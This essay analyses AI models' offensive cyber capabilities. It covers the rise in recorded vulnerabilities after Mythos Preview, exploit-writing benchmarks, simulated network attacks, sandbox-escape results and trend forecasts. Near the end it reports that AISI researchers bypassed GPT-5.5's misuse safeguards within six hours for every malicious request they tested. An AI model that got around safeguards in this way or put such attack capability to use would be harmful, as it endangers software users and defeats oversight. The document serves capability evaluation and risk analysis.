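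AI systems were therefore already finding serious flaws when Mythos Preview arrived. Carlini and colleagues gave it a one-paragraph request to find a flaw, had it rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain one, and set separate copies to work on different files. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand runs found a 27-year-old flaw that could let an outsider crash a machine, along with several dozen other findings. The thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

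### The surge in recorded flaws

Software makers and researchers publish most of the flaws they find in a public register called CVE, usually with a severity score out of ten. Flaws that score 7 or more count as high or critical. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical flaws at 21 large software makers and open-source projects was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April through a programme called Project Glasswing.

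The counts have kept climbing. Epoch AI (2026) later put the same 21 organisations at about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July. Before April their monthly record had been about 490. (An earlier version of the June comparison gave a rise of more than 3.5 times instead of just over three, because the register's older entries have since changed.)

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* also gives monthly totals for every organisation that contributes to the register. The table is based on its figures as of 5 December.

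| Month | High and critical flaws | Multiple of 2025 average | Share of all recorded flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 | 1.0 | 41% |
| January 2026 | 2,035 | 1.2 | 48% |
| February | 1,905 | 1.2 | 43% |
| March | 2,926 | 1.8 | 49% |
| April | 2,561 | 1.6 | 45% |
| May | 3,247 | 2.0 | 48% |
| June | 4,125 | 2.5 | 53% |
| July | 5,421 | 3.3 | 56% |
| August | 7,045 | 4.3 | 58% |
| September | 7,748 | 4.7 | 52% |
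| October | 8,492 | 5.2 | 50% |
| November | 7,995 | 4.9 | 46% |

This wider series shows no leap in April. The count set a record in March, dipped, and then rose by about 22% a month until October. That looks more like a change of slope than a jump, and the growth may now be levelling off. Critical flaws peaked at 1,814 in August and fell to 1,439 by November, while the total number of recorded flaws kept rising. Perhaps the worst flaws are becoming harder to find, or people are reporting more minor ones. Nearly 1,500 of November's flaws have no severity score yet, so that month's share of serious flaws may rise.

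The register dates flaws by when they were published, which can be months after they were found. AISLE's 12 flaws entered it in January after months of work. Anthropic's team had found thousands of flaws by 7 April, but developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so many of its early discoveries may not have appeared until the summer. But Epoch AI notes that people were already using Mythos Preview before the announcement, which may have raised the March figure. Reporting habits also affect the counts. In 2024 Linux began registering thousands of ordinary bug fixes, which raised the counts even though nobody had become better at finding flaws.

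### Money and ability

Suppose a company runs 1,000 searches a month and finds 10 serious flaws. It could find 36 by buying a model that finds 3.6 times as many per search, or by running 3,600 searches with the old one, provided they don't keep finding the same flaws. Either way, the register would show a 260% rise, about what Epoch AI found for May.

Both things changed in April. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models. By comparison, the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge spent $359,000 between them on computing and language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. OpenAI started a similar programme in May.

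Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon and Cisco are among both the launch partners listed by Anthropic (2026) and Epoch AI's 21 organisations. That may be why the 21 show a much steeper rise in April and May than the register as a whole. But the partners received the better model and the money to run it at the same time, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money.

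A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget. Carlini and colleagues came closest, running each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Each model had the same number of runs, but the test did not hold the cost of each run constant, and not every crash is a security problem. Still, the results suggest that the new model finds a little over twice as many flaws per run. If the same holds for serious flaws, most of the fivefold rise by July must have come from more searching or from other models.

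Epoch AI reached a similar view. It judged Mythos Preview very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but said earlier models had also been very good.

### Small models and a well-searched project

AISLE tried to show that finding flaws didn't require a model like Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, it gave small open-weight models the code containing several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and some of the models recognised the flaws. But Mythos Preview had to work out where to look, whereas these models were given the relevant code.

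Heelan's results give some idea of how much that matters. His success rate fell from 8% to 1% when he gave o3 nearly four times as much code. But a program can cut a project into pieces and show a small model each piece in turn, and Anthropic also had each copy of Mythos Preview concentrate on one file. The harder problem for a small model is avoiding false alarms on sound code. In an invented project of 5,000 pieces, five of which contain a flaw, a model that recognises four of those five but also flags 2% of the sound pieces would produce four correct reports and about 100 false ones. Testing a model only on code known to contain a flaw doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms.

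Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test for Mythos Preview because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this to mean that earlier AI systems had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

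That may be right, but there were still flaws to find. In June AISLE announced six new flaws in curl, one of them the oldest security issue ever reported in the project. In September it announced that it had found six after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE sells a competing product and has reason to publicise such comparisons, but curl's maintainers patched the flaws. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenSSL published seven flaws. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE's system had found five of them. AISLE acknowledges that Anthropic and the Chinese company Tencent had also reported a few of the seven. We can't rank the systems without knowing what each company spent, but the software around a model and the effort put into a search clearly affect the result a great deal.

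### Fewer false alarms

Epoch AI thinks the main practical improvement in finding flaws was that Mythos Preview gave fewer false positives and judged severity better. If every report, real or false, takes an hour to check, reviewers who get 50 bad reports for each good one spend 51 hours per real flaw. At curl's ratio of four to one, they spend five hours. For a small team of volunteers, that difference could decide whether AI reports are worth reading.

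Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* reports that the software company received over 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. When the people who check reports are this short of time, a more accurate model leads to more fixed flaws even if it finds no more flaws than the previous one.

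The evidence that Mythos Preview is more accurate comes mainly from users' impressions. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and curl's maintainers both remarked on how few false positives there were, although curl's ratio of four false positives to one real flaw is slightly worse than the 28 to 8 that Heelan got from o3 on his easier test. Anthropic also had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That supports the claim about severity, but Anthropic didn't give a comparable figure for Opus 4.6.

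Mythos Preview had little room to improve on earlier AI systems at confirming memory flaws. Automatic tools can detect a memory error as a program runs, so an AI system can check a suspected flaw before reporting it. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real, though some had no bearing on security. XBOW was already using automatic checks in 2025 to confirm flaws in websites. Mythos Preview's advantage is more likely to lie in flaws that no standard tool can confirm. Epoch AI suggests that the model's skill at writing exploits helps it confirm these, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Cheap AI checking may reduce that advantage. Elastic, for example, built a system that agrees with its human reviewers 85% of the time and costs about $2 a report.

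### Dates that can be defended

A machine first found and patched flaws without human help on 4 August 2016, in software made for the purpose. An AI system first found an unknown flaw in software people actually use in August 2024, or in October 2024 if the flaw has to be exploitable. These are defensible dates for first demonstrations, but they would have been little help to a company deciding how to protect its software. After the October result, the team responsible still thought a good fuzzer would do as well.

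August 2025 is the best date for practical ability. By then several independent systems could find real flaws in important software without help, and anyone could download some of these systems. Each success in the contest cost a few hundred dollars or less. AISLE's discoveries in OpenSSL that month make it unlikely that the contest was a fluke. The date isn't perfect, because most of the flaws in the contest were planted and the systems still missed nine of them. 5 February 2026 is a better date for bulk discovery by a general-purpose model on public sale.

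The case for April 2026 is that large software companies then began using a very capable model, with a large budget, to search their own products for flaws, although access was limited to roughly 50 organisations at first. Even as a date for widespread use, April is a little early, because the number of serious flaws in the whole register didn't pass its March level until May or reach twice that level until August.

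## Claude Mythos Preview and the trend in writing exploits

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws in Firefox but could hardly ever exploit them. In several hundred attempts run by Anthropic, it produced two working exploits. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues counted 181. AI systems had already been finding flaws for years, so the case for a jump depends mostly on the ability to write exploits.

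### 181 exploits from a handful of flaws

According to Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's tests, the model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It also received the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. It had to exploit one of the flaws behind the crashes and copy a secret file that JavaScript alone cannot copy. It made five attempts from each group of crashes, or 250 in all.

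The 181 were successful attempts, not different attacks. Almost all of them used the same two flaws, whichever crashes the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Choosing the most promising flaw was part of the task, so repeatedly settling on the same two is a sign of skill. But the large difference in successes mainly shows that Mythos Preview was far more reliable on a few good targets.

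Counting partial successes narrows the gap. Mythos Preview gained some control of the program in another 29 attempts, bringing its total to 210 of 250, or 84%. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, gives 15.2% for Opus 4.6, or 38 attempts. Mythos Preview wrote complete exploits about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6, but had at least partial success about five and a half times as often.

Anthropic ran the test without Firefox's process sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer, and without the browser's other layers of defence. An attacker would need more flaws to get past those. *Against credulous AI hype* criticises enthusiastic accounts of the result for leaving this out. The criticism is fair, though Anthropic did disclose the missing defences. The comparison between the two models still holds because both faced the same weakened target, but both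 might have scored zero with every defence switched on.

Some evidence comes from better-defended targets. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote one browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped from the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. They could not publish the details because nobody had yet fixed the flaws. The model also took full control of ten fully patched open-source programs, whereas Opus 4.6 had never got past the third of five levels of severity. But Mythos Preview failed to turn a flaw in virtual-machine software into a working exploit, and in tests by outside testers, an early version could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

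*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller comparison, made possible by two academic tests that appeared in the following weeks. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and keeps V8's own sandbox on. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in V8, Linux and other software, and its main version switches the protections off. The table lists both tests alongside Anthropic's results and AISI's simulated network attack.

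| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Full control | 2 in several hundred | 181 of 250 | about 90 |
| Firefox | Any progress | 38 of 250 | 210 of 250 | 5.5 |
| ExploitBench | Full control | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 | – |
| ExploitGym | Full control through the given flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | 10 |
| ExploitGym | Full control through any flaw | 36 of 898 | 226 of 898 | 6.3 |
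| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 67% | 83% | 1.2 |
| AISI network | Finishing all 32 steps | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| AISI network | Average steps completed | 16 | 22 | 1.4 |

The ratios range from 1.2 to about 90 for the same two models. CyberGym could not have shown a large ratio, because a model that already scores 67% can improve by at most half. It also tests only an early stage of an attack. On ExploitBench, every model could trigger the flaws, but only those from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside the V8 sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of it. The models differ most at the last stage, which requires success at all the earlier ones.

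*Claude Mythos #3* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that all-or-nothing tests make steady progress look sudden. Scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, rose from 17% to 100% in eighteen months, and people compared each model's hacking to that of a better student than the last. The newsletter responds that the final level is sometimes the one that matters, as it is for an attacker who needs a working exploit.

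### The simulated networks

In AISI's 32-step attack, finished runs went from none to three in ten, while the average rose by only six steps. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps between them. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. (This is slightly unfair to Mythos Preview, because it removes the model's best runs and keeps those of Opus 4.6.)

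The network was also an easy target. AISI gave the model a foothold inside it, nobody defended it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second network called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

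AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its training. It finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better than the earlier checkpoint at this attack, because two equally good versions could differ by at least as much as these did in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

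Anthropic gave its partners the newer version on 7 April. The first model to finish the 32-step attack was therefore an unreleased version that existed before the announcement. Partners were already using the version that first finished Cooling Tower when AISI reported that result weeks later. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model coming out. A chart that gives "Mythos Preview" one point and one date doesn't show the jump between versions.

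### Seven months on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into an index. Its method, a modified version of the one behind its general index, doesn't require a result for every model on every test. The tests include puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to find hidden text, and attacks on smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. For AISI's networks, Epoch AI used the average number of steps completed, so models got no extra credit for finishing a run.

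Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line. The 90% interval is wide, at three to thirteen months, partly because Epoch AI read many scores off published charts and companies counted successes differently. Some counted a task as solved if a model managed it once in as many as 16 attempts, whereas others allowed only one attempt.

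Some people had looked at the same model in April and seen nothing unusual, partly because most of the tests available then were too easy to separate strong models. Suppose an index predicts a model's score as σ(C − D), where C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. Two models with capabilities of 3 and 5 would score 95% and 99% on a test with a difficulty of 0, but 27% and 73% on a test with a difficulty of 4. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, so nobody could tell from that test how much harder a puzzle the model might have solved.

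ExploitBench and ExploitGym supplied harder tests. Epoch AI still had to adjust the scale, because not every flaw can give an attacker full control. ExploitGym estimates that 60% to 70% of its flaws can, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits are 27% of that maximum, which leaves plenty of room for later models to improve.

The other reason was that early comparisons often used the earlier checkpoint, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So people who said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were level and people who said Mythos Preview was far ahead could both have been describing their data correctly.

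Most of the lead comes from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the AISI networks and the smart contracts. Anthropic ran its models on three of the four. ExploitBench's developers checked the transcripts, and AISI is independent, so there is no particular reason to doubt the results. But with only four sources, the estimate could move by several months when someone adds a fifth. The analysis published only a month earlier had put the lead at three weeks.

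### How fast tasks are getting longer

Both of AISI's estimates from the winter of 2025–26 were already steep. A doubling time of 8 months means that the length of task a model can complete grows 2.8 times a year, and one of 4.7 months means 5.9 times. The conversion is:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Other groups have measured time horizons with similar methods. The Decoder's article *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that METR, a non-profit research group, developed the approach for software tasks, and that Lyptus Research applied it to security with help from ten professional experts.

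| Who and what | Period | Success rate | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, security, estimate of November 2025 | – | 50% and 80% | 8 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, security, estimate of February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, security | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, security | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| METR, software, original estimate | Since 2019 | 50% | 7 | 3.3 times |
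| METR, software, as calculated by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 | 7.2 times |

The groups agree that progress since 2024 has been faster than before. Lyptus and AISI differ by a month on the recent pace, a gap that a change of tasks could easily produce. To check how much its figure depended on any one model, AISI left each out in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Growth rates are easier to compare than the horizons themselves. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) estimated a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, with a doubling time of about 5 months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Lyptus measured roughly three hours. Different test conditions explain at least part of this tenfold gap, since Peters allowed models a single attempt at each answer, while Lyptus gave them a budget of two million tokens.

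The token budget greatly affects a model's measured horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. On Lyptus's trend, that increase equals ten months of progress, more than the lead Epoch AI found for Mythos Preview. Some of the increase must come from giving the model a second try at those tasks.

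AISI therefore caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allowed in the simulated networks. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It uses the cap to give every model the same allowance, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Even with the cap, AISI could not measure the models' horizons precisely in the spring. Researchers find a horizon by plotting a model's success rate against task length, fitting a curve, and reading off the length at which success falls to the chosen level. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The researchers knew that the curve must fall somewhere beyond 12 hours, but they had no tasks long enough to show where.

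This is why AISI could not say whether the results showed a one-off break or a faster trend. Both models were clearly above the old line, but how far above was mostly guesswork. Human timings were scarcest for the same six tasks. Settling the question would require a new set of much longer tasks and running the older models on them as well.

Epoch AI found that Mythos 5, which arrived in June, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview at security tasks. On one set of simulated attacks from the security company Irregular, the score rose from 29% to 37%. We'd expect a small gain like this two months after a jump, though two months is a short time in which to detect a change in the rate of progress. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its security tests.

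The choice of scale can also make the jump look smaller. Cheng and colleagues measured how much simulated money models could steal from 12 smart contracts, and the total had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, 75% more than the next-best model, which is about 17 days of progress at that pace. The total depends mostly on a few valuable contracts, and Mythos Preview exploited all 12, so the trend cannot continue on this set.

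### Did general ability jump too?

Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, we should see a similar jump on broader tests.

Anthropic tested whether its models' capabilities had begun to improve faster. It built its own version of Epoch AI's general index from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its own best models, one before a chosen date and one after. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date.

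*Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes behind those figures. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and with the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure is based on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released two months apart. Two points aren't enough to distinguish a jump from a change of slope, so that figure is one good result converted to an annual rate.

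It is more informative to ask how far above the old line the new model was. The same page quotes Anthropic's answer from the system card for Opus 4.7, a smaller model that came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. The calculation uses a past rate of 13.6 points a year:

- Mythos Preview: 5.8 points above the line, or about 5 months ahead.
- Opus 4.7: 1.0 point above the line, or about 1 month ahead.

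Five months is close to Epoch AI's figure for security and well within its interval, so both figures could easily reflect the same jump. The next model was back near the old trend.

That pattern fits the simplest explanation, which is that Mythos Preview is a much larger model. Anthropic charges about five times as much for it as for Opus 4.6, and Todd infers in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it is about five times as large. A company can train one unusually large model, but it can't make its models five times larger every two months. Anthropic attributes the gains to advances by its human researchers but keeps those advances secret, so outsiders can't check how much was due to size and how much to better methods.

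A more worrying possibility is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, in which case the steeper slope would persist. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. But Mythos Preview was built with the help of earlier models, and the company calculates that even a fourfold gain would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Todd is more sceptical and cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, that the model really made staff about 1.6 times as productive.

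### Compared with whom?

Ramez Naam had to convert Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch AI's public scale to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. Todd puts the converted score at about 161 and says it is probably a little high.

Epoch AI has since published the trend for the whole field. The best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 when the trend was at 157.1, so it was almost two months behind. By early April the trend had reached 159.5, so a score of 161 would put Mythos Preview about five weeks ahead in general capability.

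Greenblatt doubted that the rescaled comparison was meaningful, and others have found specific weaknesses in it. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that one of Naam's converted scores, for the older Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the public figure. Todd suggests that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and independent work, and Epoch AI's to mathematics, so no simple conversion could be exact. *Claude Mythos #3* accepts the conversion but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. It argues that Claude models have particular weaknesses that hold them back on Epoch AI's index, and that Mythos Preview presumably shares them, so something has changed if it no longer trails.

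That argument is persuasive about Anthropic, since anyone predicting the company's next model in March would have been off by about five months. Across the whole field, however, the new model's lead was only about a month in general ability, compared with seven months in security. Both indexes cover all companies, so the choice of companies doesn't fully explain the difference. The model seems to have been particularly good at writing exploits, or at the long, independent coding work they require.

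Later results fit this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, the same day as Mythos 5. It scored 162.5 against a trend of 162.0, about two weeks ahead. (Epoch AI used Fable 5 itself in drawing the line, and the uncertainty in its score is worth nearly three months either way.)

METR's time horizons could have provided another measure of the trend. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March and estimated that it could complete half of all software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a recent expansion of its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

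Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every 4.2 months, a model released two months later should reach about 17 hours, so METR's central figure for Mythos Preview is almost exactly on trend. But the bottom of METR's interval would make Mythos Preview worse than Opus 4.6, and the top would put it seven months ahead of trend. The test could not have detected a jump as large as the one Epoch AI found in security.

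The forecasts people made before seeing METR's result varied just as widely. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted 16 hours from the relation between general scores and horizons in earlier models. Todd expected about 40, and *Over eight months of progress in two* reached 87 by treating the steepest slope as real. Only the 87-hour forecast falls outside METR's interval. AISI found that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0.

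### The plateau that was due in 2025

Two months before the announcement, some researchers were making the opposite argument. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025 and fitted an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential one:

time horizon = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling the curve approaches, and the other two numbers set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The fitted inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had tried the same kind of curve and put that point far in the future.

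The S-curve had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. The researchers chose it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a small early model as much weight as a recent one. They acknowledged that the two were not directly comparable. They said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show how easily 15 data points can fit more than one prediction of the future.

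An S-curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025, so the curve still predicts that horizons would never exceed twice their fitted level for that month. At AISI's estimate of METR's pace, they would have almost quadrupled by the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6, four days before the date on the paper. Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, so the plateau this curve predicted did not happen.

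Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, each following an S-curve. As the first levels off, the second takes over, and their product can look like a single exponential for years. They put the inflection point for basic models at November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Progress would slow after that unless another technology took over.

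By 1 September, no model in Epoch AI's general index had beaten Fable 5's June score, although the trend had risen by about three points. This briefly looked as though it might support the same conclusion, but there had been three-month gaps between records before, including two in the winter of 2024–25, when progress was supposedly at its fastest.

The half of the model that concerns basic ability has done worse. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests what OpenAI's later model can do without writing out any reasoning, which is roughly the ability that was predicted to begin levelling off in 2024. The paper estimates that it can do tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. That is years ahead of the same researchers' forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade.

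Their forecast was also an extrapolation, and it erred in the other direction. Ge and colleagues were right that the data could not rule out a plateau, but it could not rule out an acceleration either. People who had seen only a smooth curve were badly wrong within months.

### Seven months and four hundred years

The study of historical technologies counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Mythos Preview's jump of seven months is about a seventeenth of that minimum, so it would not count.

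But measuring a jump in years makes it look small in a fast-moving field. The *Great Eastern*'s fivefold lead in weight put it 400 years ahead of the trend only because ships had been growing slowly. If a model's time horizon grew fivefold overnight, it would be only 11 months ahead of AISI's February trend. To be ten years ahead, it would need a horizon nearly 50 million times as long as expected. No plausible AI system, even an alarming one, could make a large jump by the standard used for ships and bridges.

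Whether a seven-month lead matters depends on how quickly everyone else can act. It is longer than the 135 days Anthropic waits, at most, before publishing the details of a flaw it has reported. Carlini and colleagues describe the model independently turning published flaws into working attacks on Linux, in one case in under a day for less than $2,000. That work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, which gave organisations some time to install the update before anyone could use the flaw against them.

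Evaluators lost time too. The first tests hard enough to separate Mythos Preview from its rivals came out in the weeks after Anthropic announced it, and AISI had run out of long tasks. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. A security team that had planned by the old trend would have expected the first such model in about November 2026, around the time it would have had to be ready for them to be widely available.

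## How quickly other models caught up with Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, only about 50 organisations could use it. Two weeks later Sherman passed on estimates from security researchers that abilities like Mythos Preview's would be widespread in 9 to 12 months. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Goldstein relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. In July AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI didn't present its figure as a forecast, though readers could easily use it as one.

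| Estimate | Months after 7 April | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's lag, as reported in April | About 6 | October 2026 |
| Open-weight lag, as AISI measured it in July | 4 to 7 | August to November 2026 |
| Open-weight lag through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Widespread abilities, according to Sherman | 9 to 12 | January to April 2027 |

These estimates concern different events. OpenAI could match Mythos Preview without giving anyone else access to its model, and an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview but need hardware that few people have.

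### Sixteen days

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). AISI had published its tests of GPT-5.5 by 30 April, when Willison (2026) pointed out that the model, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest of AISI's short hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. In May, AISI reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 as well.

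But GPT-5.5 had drawn level with the earlier checkpoint. The version that Anthropic's partners were using finished the attack six times in ten, and Epoch AI found it well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of trend, and the April version of Mythos Preview was seven. We can turn that into a gap between the two models:

- Mythos Preview: 7 April plus 7 months, a level the trend would have reached in early November 2026.
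- GPT-5.5: 23 April plus 2 to 3 months, a level the trend would have reached between late June and late July.
- Gap: roughly three and a half to four and a half months of progress.

Both estimates are uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 is one to five months), so the real gap could be anywhere from zero to most of a year.

Other companies caught up with Mythos Preview over the summer, at least on the network attack. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), counted four publicly released closed models that had completed the attack, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. By late September AISI was publishing tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which later broke into a simulated network that Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 had failed to break into. The report that OpenAI was six months behind therefore greatly overstated the gap if OpenAI is compared with the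 earlier checkpoint, but was roughly right if it is compared with the April version.

GPT-5.5 came with safeguards against misuse, but AISI's researchers took six hours to find a way around them that worked on every malicious request they tested. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. If what matters is when outsiders could first use such abilities, one could argue for April 2026, months before any date in the table.

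### How AISI measures the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag of two Chinese open-weight models. For each one, AISI looks for an earlier closed model with similar scores and counts the months between the two release dates. The scores come from 70 short tasks, which each model attempted five times, and from AISI's simulated networks.

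| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Simulated networks | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than DeepSeek's model and had not been among the best closed models for security, but it did better on the 32-step attack. The headline range describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. CAISI combined tests from several fields and put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind.

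Both models lag further on the networks than on the short tasks. One likely reason is that small differences in reliability, which barely show on short tasks, compound over 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit on each short task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks. The lower limit holds back the newest models most, but it doesn't seem to explain the result either. AISI treats the networks as the weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

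Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, although the extra attempts wouldn't help much if the model kept getting stuck at the same point.

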